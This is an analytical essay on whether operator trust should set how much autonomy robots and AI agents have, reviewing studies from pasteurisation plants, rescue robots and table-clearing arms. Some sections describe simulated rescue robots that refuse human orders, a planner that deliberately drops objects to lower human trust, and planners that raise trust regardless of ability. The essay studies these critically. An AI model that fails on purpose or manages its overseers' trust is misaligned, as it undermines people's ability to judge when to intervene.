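# Is Operator Trust the Right Signal for Dividing Control Between Human and Machine?

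## What it means to allocate control, and how to judge a signal for it

Allocating control means deciding whether a human or a machine acts on a task, and which of them may override the other. For example, suppose a robot arm is about to lift a wine glass off a crowded table. Its operator, the person who supervises the machine or shares control with it, has a second or two to press the stop button. The arm may break the glass if it continues, but stopping it means moving the glass by hand, which takes time and carries a small risk of dropping it.

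Designers can settle such cases in advance, leave them to the operator, or have software settle them during the task. Software needs a signal to base this on, and roboticists have tried using the operator's trust. Under trust-gated control, a machine does more by itself when it estimates that the operator's trust is high, and less when it estimates that trust is low. This is appealing because a nervous operator will probably press the button anyway. But an operator can be nervous about an arm that never drops anything, or relaxed about one that often does, so it is an open question whether trust should determine how control is divided. The question also arises for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, because someone has to choose what they may do without asking.

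### Who sets the autonomy level

A machine's autonomy level is how much it may do without human action or approval. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offer a framework for deciding which functions to automate, and how far, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At the lowest level of its ten-level scale, the human does everything unaided, and at the next, the computer offers a set of options. At some higher levels, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. At others, it goes ahead unless the operator objects in time, as in the example of the arm and the wine glass.

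The simplest way to choose a level is to choose it once, at the design stage. Ten psychologists compared what people and machines each did better in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report for the US Air Navigation Development Board on how the two might share the work of air traffic control. They judged people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. They judged machines better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. Engineers call this comparison the Fitts list. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter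 and Dodou, 2011) explains that, read literally, the list implies that a designer should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to people.

Critics have objected to the list for decades, and much of their criticism is that it is static. It assigns each task permanently to one party, even though either could do many of the tasks acceptably. A more radical objection, which de Winter and Dodou trace to Dekker and Woods, is that automating a function creates new strengths and weaknesses in the people who remain, often ones nobody planned for, rather than simply removing a human weakness. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a rough theory that correctly describes the main pattern, which is that machines take over the jobs they do better.

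Fitts and colleagues were more careful than the literal reading suggests. They warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would be able to do. They also doubted that people make good monitors. Someone who only watches grows bored and inattentive, and cannot take over sensibly in an emergency without having followed the situation. A person's ability to step in therefore depends partly on what the division of labour has had them doing beforehand, so a designer cannot treat it as fixed.

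Later designs let the autonomy level change during use. The operator changes it in adaptable automation, while the system changes it in adaptive automation. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) describe the tradeoffs in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review from a US Army laboratory. Adaptable automation leaves the pilot in charge but gives an already overtaxed pilot another task. Adaptive automation removes that task by monitoring the pilot's physiology, or facts such as the phase of flight, and adjusting itself.

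These labels are not applied consistently. *What to Automate* (2013) uses the aircraft autopilot as its example of adaptable automation because the pilot can adjust the level at any time. The Army review classifies the autopilot as static automation because its level stays the same until the pilot intervenes. Asking who changes the level helps distinguish the categories. By that test, trust-gated control is adaptive because the operator's attitude changes the level, but the operator does not choose the level and may not know that it has changed.

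Researchers disagree about whether systems should adapt themselves at all. The title of Calhoun's 2022 paper, *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, suggests that the operator should make the changes. A milder option is for a system to adapt without changing the division of control. For example, it might show less detail to a user under stress, or switch from a visual display to sound (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012).

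### Trust, reliance and calibration

Many robotics researchers have adopted the definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). The paper defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another human.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude. They place it in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance, which means letting the machine act or accepting its advice, is the behaviour at the end of the sequence. Trust and reliance often go together, but an operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it isn't worth the effort. Workload and self-confidence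 also affect reliance, which is why Lee and See resist defining trust as a behaviour. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) instead describes trust as the extent of a supervisor's willingness to delegate, which is closer to an intention.

An online experiment with 400 people shows that trust and reliance have to be measured separately. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) asked participants to let a simulated drone choose where to fly or to take over and choose for themselves. Half believed that a robot was making the drone's choices and half that another person was, though the same software made them in both cases. Participants who thought they had a human partner reported more trust, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they delegated.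 Within the robot group, reported trust alone explained people's choices less well than trust combined with their beliefs about how capable the robot was and whether it favoured risky options.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the machine performs. Lee and See give examples of two ways this can fail. The first is over-reliance, which they call misuse, where people accept the machine's output or actions when it is wrong. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take manual control as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. The second is under-use, or disuse, where people reject a machine that is right. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020) write in their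 survey of trust models, *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, that the aim is to calibrate trust, not to maximise it. Work on AI agents now uses the same vocabulary. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, for instance, over-reliance includes deferring to a system's output despite evidence against it.

But calibration on average is not enough. Suppose the arm succeeds with nine glasses in ten and the operator's trust matches that rate. If every failure involves a wet glass, and the operator trusts the arm equally with wet and dry ones, that trust doesn't help decide who should control the arm for a particular glass. Lee and See call the missing properties resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function of the machine and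 follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

Lee and See list three bases for trust in a machine: what it has done, how it works, and what its designers built it for. A person can therefore come to trust a machine more after learning its purpose, even if it succeeds no more often than before.

### Comparing expected costs

To say that a signal allocates control well or badly, one needs a standard that does not already assume the answer. A natural candidate is expected cost, meaning the cost of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. De Winter and Dodou list expected-value analysis among the methods that followed the Fitts list, and a simple version fits on one line. The machine should act when

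(1 − p_M)c < (1 − p_H)c + w

Here p_M is the probability that the machine succeeds at the task, and p_H is the probability that the human would succeed if they took over. The loss from an error is c, and the loss from taking up the human's time and attention is w. The left side is the expected loss if the machine acts. The right side is the expected loss from human error plus w.

Suppose the wine glass is worth 50 dollars, the arm succeeds 90% of the time, the operator succeeds 98% of the time, and stepping in costs 2 dollars' worth of attention. The expected cost is 0.10 × 50 = 5 dollars if the arm acts and 0.02 × 50 + 2 = 3 dollars if the operator takes over, so the operator should take over. With a 5-dollar tumbler instead, the expected costs are 50 cents and 2.10 dollars, so the arm should act even though it is still more likely to fail.

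Equivalently, the machine should act when p_H − p_M < w/c, meaning the human's advantage in probability of success is smaller than the cost of the human's time divided by the cost of an error. In the example, the human's advantage is 0.08, so the machine should act only if the object is worth less than 25 dollars. As errors become more expensive, w/c approaches zero, and the choice comes down to who is more likely to succeed, whether that is the human or the machine.

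Xie and colleagues built a similar trade-off into their experiment. Participants lost 3 points, a laboratory stand-in for w, when they took over the drone, and could earn them back if the mission succeeded. The results also point to a limitation of the inequality, which only works if human and machine agree on what counts as an error. People cared whether the drone shared their appetite for risk as well as whether it could do the job.

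The formula makes other simplifications. It uses the same c whoever breaks the glass, and it treats p_H as given even though, as Fitts and colleagues saw, a bored monitor takes over badly. It also offers only two options, while the operator with a hand near the button has a third, which is to keep watching, though that takes effort. These complications change the numbers more than the logic. Trust does not appear in the inequality, so a trust reading can help allocate control only by carrying information about one of the quantities that do appear, or by affecting whether people go along with the allocation.

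### Four tests for a signal

The comparison suggests first asking of any signal, including trust, whether it tracks who would do better now, the human or the machine. The inequality depends on the gap between p_M and p_H for this task at this moment, so a signal that tracks only the machine is not enough. Even perfectly calibrated trust, as Lee and See define it, matches only the machine's capability. Operators seem to take their own ability into account themselves. Xie and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Lee and Moray that people were more likely to rely on automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own ability.

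The second test is whether anyone can measure the signal before the decision has to be made. The operator has a second or two before the arm closes on the glass. In the study by Williams and colleagues, 51 participants filled in a 14-question trust scale before each session of a simulated search for survivors. There is time for that between sessions, but not in the middle of a grasp. Frequent self-reports can also disrupt the work, so the researchers fitted a model that estimates trust from the system's performance with few reports.

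Third, does using the signal corrupt it? It may if the signal controls a machine's freedom to act, because the machine's behaviour can then affect the signal. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues describe trust models meant to adjust a robot's performance to what the human expects, so that the human will act in a trusting way. They also describe a model that lets a robot deliberately raise or lower trust, an approach that other researchers have tried on a table-clearing robot. Such influence may well be benign, and it can correct miscalibrated trust. But if the robot can raise the signal without getting better at the task, a high signal becomes weaker evidence about p_M.

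The last test is whether people will accept the allocation and answer for the result. An operator who keeps pressing stop incurs w every time, even when the formula favors letting the machine continue. There is some evidence that the way a handover happens affects acceptance. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 Army aviators do several computer tasks at once while an adaptive system either offered to take over work or took it without asking. Voluntary handovers produced better trust scores, better-calibrated reliance, and less needless checking of tasks the automation was already handling. The study was small and used computer tasks rather than a real cockpit, but the effect was large. People must also be able to answer for the result. When the glass breaks, somebody has to explain why the arm was moving, and it seems unreasonable to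 ask that of a person who neither chose the handover nor knew about it.

The signals that designers have proposed or used differ in what they measure:

- Operator trust is the attitude defined above, which researchers estimate from questionnaires, behaviour or physiological readings.
- Comparative competence is how likely the machine is to succeed at a given task compared with the human who would otherwise do it, and some methods learn to route each case accordingly.
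- Self-assessment is the machine's own estimate of whether it will succeed at the task in front of it.
- The situation can set control through an operational design domain, the stated conditions, such as road type or weather, in which an automated system is meant to work.
- The stakes are the harm that an error would do, and how far anyone could reverse it.
- Workload and fatigue describe how much the operator is already handling and how fit they are to handle more.
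- Evaluated reliability, a candidate for setting an AI agent's permissions, is how often the system succeeds, or avoids harm, in tests or recorded use.

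## How a system sets its autonomy by the operator's trust

Operators who can switch a machine between manual and automatic control tend to use the automatic mode if they trust it. Researchers found this pattern in the 1990s with a simulated dairy, and some of them suggested that trust could therefore help decide how to divide control between operator and machine.

### Trust in the pasteurisation plant

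In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996), participants ran a computer model of a milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee later rebuilt the plant in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), and that version shows how the task worked. Raw milk flowed from a vat through a heater to a valve. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius went on to the output vat, hotter milk went to waste, and cooler milk went round again. Operators had to set the heating by hand. They could also run the pump by hand, typing in each new flow rate, or leave it to an automatic controller. In some sessions the pump ran 10% faster than requested, or at a randomly varying rate, and in some its display was wrong in the same ways. Operators rated their trust in the pump as they worked.

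Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted and did the job manually when they distrusted it. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Their trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was, which gives some support to using trust as a signal. But trust was only a rough guide to competence. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance, and distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component. Muir and Moray nevertheless proposed that trust ratings could help to "predict and optimize" how a system divides its functions between operator and machine.

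Trust alone did not explain the operators' choices. In four experiments reported in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992), operators of a similar plant rated their trust in three automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A statistical model combined these two ratings with each operator's standing bias towards manual or automatic control. It accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much the operators used the controllers, and it still worked when the plant developed different faults.

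Operators tend to choose automatic control when their trust exceeds their self-confidence, so the useful predictor is the difference between the two. Suppose one operator rates their trust in the pump at 70 out of 100 and their self-confidence at 85, while another rates them at 50 and 30. The first will probably pump by hand and the second will probably use the automatic controller, although the first trusts the pump more.

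Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned this into a mathematical model. The operator has a belief about how capable the automation is, and corrects it a little whenever new evidence comes in. Trust then follows the belief with a delay:

T(n) = (1 − s) T(n − 1) + s B(n) + noise

Here T(n) is trust at step n, B(n) is the belief about the automation's capability at that step, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly trust adjusts to that belief. Self-confidence follows the same equation, with the operator's belief about their own manual ability in place of B. The simulated operator switches to automatic control once their preference for it passes a threshold, and switches back once their preference for manual control is equally strong.

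If the operator always has good information, both beliefs approach the truth, and trust minus self-confidence settles, on average, at the real difference in capability between the machine and the person. That difference is close to p_M − p_H, the gap in success probabilities that matters for expected cost. This is probably the best theoretical reason to pay attention to what operators feel, but it supports using both ratings, not trust alone. A rule that sets autonomy by trust alone would give the pump more autonomy with the first operator above than with the second, the opposite of what the two would choose.

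The evidence for this well-known basic pattern is also limited. By Jieun Lee's account, the original participants were six male engineering students. She repeated the experiment twice in Japan. Among the nine participants whose data she could use in the first replication, trust in the pump correlated at 0.31 with use of the automatic mode. Among the ten in the second, the correlation was 0.09, not statistically significant. The first group also left the pump on automatic 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original study. She suggests that automation has become more familiar since the 1980s, or that the task was hard enough to undermine people's confidence in doing it by hand.

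Her second replication also measured self-confidence. Participants spent 31% of the time in automatic mode when their trust was higher than their self-confidence, and 25% when it was lower. The difference is in the expected direction but small. Manual pump adjustments differed more, at about 19 per session when trust was higher and 45 when it was lower. All of these figures come from only ten people, so it would be unwise to rely on any of them.

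Even a very strong correlation would show only what operators do, not whether they choose well, and there is evidence that they sometimes choose badly. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), operators of a pasteurisation plant switched to manual when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances interfered with their manual control, very few switched to automatic, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. Saving effort can't have been the reason, because engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command. A system that learned to divide control the way these operators did would have repeated their mistake.

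### The steps of trust-gated control

A trust-gated system repeatedly estimates the operator's trust, converts the estimate into an autonomy level, acts at that level, observes how the operator responds, and updates the estimate.

To gauge trust, the system can ask the operator or infer it from other evidence. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review of research for European air traffic management, suggests that a system could in theory infer trust from how often or how quickly a controller interacts with the automation, but only after a firm link between these measures and trust has been established. The correlations in Jieun Lee's replications suggest that such a link may be hard to establish, or may have to be established separately for each person.

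The simplest rule for the second step is to raise the autonomy level in proportion to trust. A designer could also use a threshold, so that a robot arm asks before each grasp only when the operator's trust is below 50 out of 100. Either rule reduces everything the operator thinks about the machine to one number. In the drone experiment by Xie and colleagues, participants first watched the drone search for targets and then decided whether to let it make maps and fight fires, without seeing how those missions turned out. They seemed to carry over their beliefs about its ability separately from their beliefs about how much risk it would take, depending on what the new task had in common with the old one. A single trust score from the search task would not distinguish between these two kinds of belief.

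Next the machine acts, and the operator intervenes, sends a command or leaves it alone. Finally, the system updates its estimate of the operator's trust. The model by Williams and colleagues calculates the next level of trust from the current level, the machine's latest performance and the mission conditions. It weights good and bad performance differently because some people lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. Williams and colleagues also grouped people with similar responses into clusters. A system could then match a new operator to a cluster, which should take less data than fitting a model to that person from scratch.

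In this basic cycle, the machine only reacts to trust. Some planners also choose actions partly for their effect on the operator's trust. The trust-POMDP, for example, treats trust as a hidden state that the robot can influence.

### A worked example: rescue robots that may refuse orders

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, built a complete system of this kind and tested it in a simulated rescue after an earthquake. One person and two robots search damaged buildings for victims. Fire blocks some entrances, and gas is leaking in one building and will eventually explode. The robots can put out fires and carry injured people, while only the human can treat injuries. The human and the robots can all search buildings and shut off the gas, but only the robots can detect the leak and estimate its location.

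The human can ask a robot what it is doing or tell it to go to a particular building. Sometimes an instruction conflicts with the robot's current plan, for instance when the robot is heading to the leak and the human sends it to look for a victim somewhere else. The robot can then obey, or refuse and name the building it is prioritizing.

Li and Zhang define the autonomy level in terms of these conflicts:

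autonomy = 1 − α

where α is the probability that the robot follows an instruction that contradicts its own reasoning. At an autonomy level of 0.9, the robot refuses nine such instructions in ten. At 0.1, it obeys nine in ten. This is easy to put into software, but it is a blunt measure. The same probability applies to every conflict, whether the instruction would take the robot away from a gas leak or merely change the order in which it searches two buildings.

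To set this level, the system needs an estimate of trust during the mission. The operator is far away, so the robots can't observe their face or measure their skin conductance. All they receive is a stream of commands. Li and Zhang therefore borrowed a method from the study of social networks, the relational event model, which estimates how often each member of a group will send each kind of message to each other member. The rate for a given message is

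λ = λ₀ exp(θ₁S₁ + θ₂S₂ + … )

where λ₀ is a baseline rate. Each S is a feature of the situation, such as how often this sender has sent this kind of message before, whether the sender is the human, or how much the human trusts the robot. Each θ is a weight that gives the strength and direction of a feature's effect. If trust has a negative weight for status questions, a person who trusts a robot more will ask it what it is doing less often.

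The system learns the weights during a practice period. Participants send commands as they play and then report how much they trust each robot, so the system has both the messages and the trust ratings, and can find the weights that make the messages most likely. In the mission itself, the weights stay fixed and trust becomes the unknown. After each short window of time, the system applies Bayes' theorem:

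new probability of a trust level ∝ probability of the observed commands at that trust level × old probability of that trust level

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that trust can only be 0.2 or 0.8 and the system begins by treating the two as equally likely. Its average estimate is 0.5. The operator then sends a burst of status questions, and the weights learned in practice make such a burst three times as likely at low trust as at high trust. The probability of low trust rises to 75%, and the average estimate falls to 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the robot sets its autonomy equal to this estimate, it will now obey 65% of the instructions that conflict with its plan, up from 50%. (The inference is partly circular, because the operator's commands also respond to how the robot has just behaved.)

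Li and Zhang suggest that safety-critical work may call for a risk-averse summary of the trust estimate instead of the average. Such a summary could give extra weight to the possibility that trust is low. But a lower trust estimate makes the robot more obedient, and in a building full of gas, it isn't cautious to obey someone who can't detect the gas.

Li and Zhang also recognise that matching autonomy to trust can waste a capable robot. Operators with little trust may micromanage the robots or stop using them, which worsens the results and gives everyone more work. The system therefore uses the proportional rule only while the relationship is stable. At the start of a mission, and after something has damaged trust, the robots act to increase it. Li and Zhang took this pattern from punctuated equilibrium, a model from evolutionary biology in which short bursts of change interrupt long stable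 periods.

The methods they list for repairing trust include apologising, denying fault, stating that the robot is aware of the situation, reporting how uncertain it is, and showing the operator only the situations that need immediate action. Early in a mission, for example, a robot might explain itself and ask for confirmation whenever its decision goes against a command. If the operator later loses trust because a robot seems to have abandoned a victim, the robot can report the estimated probability of danger elsewhere instead of simply lowering its autonomy level.

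### The experiment with 16 students

Li and Zhang tested the system on 16 college students. In practice, each student played as many trials as they wanted with one robot set to an autonomy level of 0.9 and another set to 0.1, then rated their trust in each on a ten-point scale. They then played under two conditions, in an order that varied between students. In the baseline condition, each robot kept a fixed autonomy level that matched the trust the student had reported after practice. In the other, the robots tracked trust during the mission, adjusted their autonomy to it and used the repair methods.

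A mission counted as a success if the gas did not explode. The adaptive robots succeeded almost 100% of the time, significantly more often than the baseline robots, and the students sent them significantly fewer commands. Successful missions took about as long in both conditions. The students also rated the adaptive robots higher on all five survey questions, including how helpful the robots were and how much they acted like team members. All 16 students said they would choose the adaptive version in future, though two thought it should have a manual override or a way to stop using the robots.

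These are good results for the system as a whole, but they are much weaker evidence about whether trust should set autonomy, because trust set it in both conditions. The baseline used a trust reading from the practice phase and never revised it, while the adaptive system used a current reading and tried to improve it. The study did not test a robot that decided whether to obey by comparing its own chance of being right with the human's.

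Such a comparison would often have been easy. Success depended on preventing an explosion, and only the robots could detect the gas. When a student unknowingly ordered a robot away from the leak, the robot had much better information than the student, and a mistake could make the whole mission fail. Under the expected-cost inequality, the machine should act in this case, however little the operator trusts it. But under trust-gated control, a robot with an autonomy level of 0.4 would abandon the leak on six out of ten such orders. The gate itself may therefore have caused much of the harm that the adaptive system avoided.

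Li and Zhang's explanation of the result fits this reading. They observed that people tended to have little trust in the robots at first, and that the repair methods gradually raised it, which allowed the robots to keep operating at a high level of autonomy. The team did better because the repair methods led people to stop restricting the robots. This might matter a great deal in an actual rescue, where an operator who distrusts a robot could switch it off. But the methods worked because the robots deserved more trust than they were getting. The experiment did not include missions in which the human had the better information and the robots' plan was wrong. In those missions, the same reassurances could have made things worse.

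It is also hard to tell which part of the adaptive system improved the results. The repair messages may have raised trust, but some also contained useful facts. A student who learns that a building is in danger of exploding has less reason to send the robot elsewhere, even if their trust in it hasn't changed. A third condition could have separated these effects by giving the robots a high, fixed autonomy level and the same explanations. If those robots had done just as well, there would have been little need to estimate trust from the students' commands. The students may also have preferred the adaptive version simply because its robots gave explanations.

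Neither this study nor the pasteurisation experiments compared control based on trust with control based on any other signal. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) studied automation that changes its level with the situation and can make decisions itself when time is short. They then analysed how far people trusted it, but trust played no part in setting the level.

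The rescue game would suit a direct comparison. One group of robots could set their autonomy by the operator's trust, and another by who was likelier to be right about the conflict at hand. Both groups would give the same explanations, and the human would have the gas detector in half of the missions. The second group should obey far more often as soon as the human had the detector, while the first would do so only if the operator's trust happened to fall.

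## Treating trust as a state to be managed

A robot can also use an estimate of its operator's trust to predict what the operator will do, without letting the estimate decide how much the robot may do. An operator with little trust will probably press the stop button, so the robot can plan around that or try to change the operator's mind first. Li and Zhang's rescue robots did some of this when they explained themselves to win back trust. A planner based entirely on this idea aims for the best result for the team and takes trust into account only because it affects what the human does next.

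### A robot that clears the bottles first

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2020) built such a planner for a robot arm that clears a table with a human partner. They had noticed that newcomers stopped the arm from taking the wine glass, although it could handle every object on the table. Their planner, the trust-POMDP, is named after the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for planning when some relevant facts are hidden. Here the hidden fact is the human's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot assigns a probability to each level, updates the probabilities during the task, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward for the task.

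The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the human either stays put or steps in and moves the object instead. The team's reward depends on the object and on what happens to it:

| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Human steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

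By these numbers, the human should leave the glass to the robot only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time, since 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 9 = 0. The break-even point for the can is 67%, and failing with a bottle carries no penalty.

To plan ahead, the robot needs to know how trust changes and how it affects the human's choices. Chen and colleagues fitted a model of each to data from 222 online participants, who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust after each object. Trust changes according to a linear-Gaussian rule:

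next trust = α × current trust + β + noise

The noise is normally distributed. Its spread and the values of α and β depend on what has just happened, such as a success with a bottle or an intervention on the glass. In the fitted model, trust rose after the robot succeeded, fell after it failed, and stayed level or fell slightly when the human intervened. Failures also lowered trust more when it was high.

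The model of the human's choice has two steps:

b = S(γ × trust + η)

probability of staying put = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

Here b is the human's belief that the robot will succeed with this object, and γ and η are numbers fitted for each kind of object. S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Under this softmax rule, people usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher expected reward. Suppose someone gives the robot a 50% chance of succeeding with the glass. The expected reward is −3, and the model predicts that they will stay put only 5% of the time. If greater trust raises their belief to 90%, the expected reward is 1.8 and they stay put 86% of the time. The same change in belief about a bottle raises the figure only from 62% to 71%. So a robot that has to move the glass has a reason to earn some trust first by moving the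 bottles, where little is at stake.

Chen and colleagues compared this planner with a "myopic" one that ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first. Online, 201 participants worked with videos of the robot, and another 20 worked with a real arm in person. The robot succeeded in every trial. The trust-POMDP robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Participants intervened on the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in person than with the myopic robot. Interventions on the can fell by 54% online and disappeared in person. Teams with the trust-POMDP robot earned significantly more reward in both settings.

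The in-person groups had ten people each, and each person faced the glass only once. A drop from seven people stepping in to two would be 71%. The online result is firmer, but neither experiment shows that the robot needed to estimate anyone's trust. A robot with a fixed rule to move cheap objects first would have cleared the table in much the same order, and Chen and colleagues did not test one. Average trust also developed about equally in the two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes count for more, so people who let the myopic robot take the glass at the start gained a lot of trust in it.

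Adding trust to the model of human choices improved its fit only slightly. The log-likelihood, which is higher when a model makes the observed choices more probable, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without it. The trust model also has two adjustable numbers for each kind of object, while the other model has one. A common correction, the Akaike criterion, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each adjustable number, so the three extra ones would cancel almost the whole gain. Chen and colleagues point to large differences between users, which neither model captures. Trust probably did affect what people did with the glass, but knowing someone's trust barely improved the robot's predictions over those based on the object alone.

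### Failing on purpose

Trust can also be too high. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time and whose model includes that failure rate. The human should now step in, because leaving the glass to the robot has an expected reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8. They also let the robot fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3.

In this version the robot reaches for the can first, to find out how much the human trusts it. If the human steps in, trust is probably low already, and the robot moves on to the glass, expecting the human to step in again. If the human stays put, the robot infers that trust is high. It then drops the bottles on purpose, one after another, and reaches for the glass only once the human has become nervous enough to stop it. The search for the highest expected reward produced this sequence without anyone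 programming it, because dropping three bottles loses at most 0.9 in reward and breaking the glass loses 9.

A robot that tried to maximise trust instead began with the glass. Trust is lowest at the start, so the human is most likely to step in before the robot can fail, and a failure then does less damage to trust. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the reward-maximising policy averaged −1.36 and the trust-maximising policy −1.65. The difference is statistically reliable, but it depends on simulated humans who behave exactly as the fitted model predicts, and the robot's deliberate dropping of bottles was not tested with real people.

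The strategy also depends heavily on the task's rules, which required the robot to keep reaching for objects until the table was clear and did not let it speak. In most kitchens, a robot that predicts it will probably break the glass could take the simpler option of leaving it for the human.

Other planners make high trust a goal in itself. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) plans routes for a simulated self-driving car that must visit three junctions in order. The driver's trust must never fall below 2 out of 7, and at the last junction it must have at least an even chance of being 6 or more. The choice of roads affects trust because it determines whether the car meets pedestrians, obstacles or oncoming trucks. In a simulator test with 21 drivers, the car met the full specification on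 85% of trust-aware trips and 77.5% of trips by the shortest route. Average trust was 4.60 on the trust-aware trips and 4.39 on the others. The specification has no term for how well the car drives, so a car that handled trucks badly could satisfy it by avoiding trucks until the driver felt confident. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, the policy that raised trust without regard to ability did worse.

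### Adjusting advice to the user's trust

An AI assistant can respond to a user's trust in gentler ways than dropping things. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested several of them on people who received advice from an assistant on 30 problems in a row. For each problem, users first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer and its stated confidence before making a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

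Lay people with at least an undergraduate degree answered two-option school science questions, and were right 67% of the time without help. Doctors diagnosed synthetic patients by choosing from four possible conditions based on a list of symptoms, and were right 74% of the time without help. Most of the experiments used a simulated assistant so that Srinivasan and Thomason could control its errors. One version was right 71% of the time and gave accurate confidence estimates. Another, which only the lay people used, was right 64% of the time and gave confidence estimates that were too high.

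The analysis covers the cases in which the user's first answer differed from the assistant's. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher. Across the two tasks, the correlation between trust and the rate at which users switched to the assistant's answer was 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations are between averages, because the analysis pooled the interactions at each trust level, and a single user's next choice is much harder to predict. They still show that accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones both depend on trust.

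Srinivasan and Thomason then changed what the assistant did when trust was very low or very high. When a user's trust was 4 or lower, the assistant added a short explanation supporting its answer. Depending on the task, this cut the rejection of correct advice in those moments by 13% to 31% and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%. When trust was 9 or 10, the assistant instead gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. Acceptance of wrong advice fell by 10% to 23%, and accuracy rose by 8% to 20%. Using both in the same session worked better overall than using either alone.

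The timing of supporting explanations seems to matter, since users who saw them on every problem did not improve in the same way, and the doctors among them did worse than doctors who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw explanations so often, some of them misleading, began to discount them all. Users also had to wait 15 seconds with each supporting explanation before making their final choice, so some of the benefit may have come from the wait.

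They tested delays separately on the science questions. When trust was high, a forced ten-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, the assistant displayed the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before answering, although no extra thinking took place. The message did not help.

The explanations also worked with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the science questions. Accuracy at the extremes of trust rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. Rejection of correct advice at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and acceptance of wrong advice at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. Each group had only 30 people, and fewer would have reached the extremes. In the earlier experiments, averaging by user instead of by interaction left most conditions with fewer than ten people who had enough low-trust or high-trust moments to count, though the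 trends were similar.

This is much better evidence that a trust signal is useful than the table-clearing experiments provide, because the researchers also gave some users the same explanations regardless of trust. The signal determined the kind of help the user received, not how much control the assistant had. When trust was high, the assistant encouraged more checking.

But the assistant knew each user's trust only because users reported it after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from the record of answers, using the assistant's accuracy on the last five problems, the gap between its accuracy and the user's, two running averages of its successes, and a regression model. On sessions held back for testing, the estimates' correlations with reported trust ranged from 0.25 to 0.51. No method scored above 0.5 on F1 at detecting either low or high trust. F1 combines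 the share of real cases that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A detector would score 0.5 if it missed half of the low-trust moments and half of its alarms were false. An assistant that relied on it would often defend its advice to people who already trusted it. Asking for ratings did little harm in the experiment, where accuracy was 61.9% with the question and 60.2% without it. But few doctors would want to answer it after every patient.

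### Whether managing trust is manipulation

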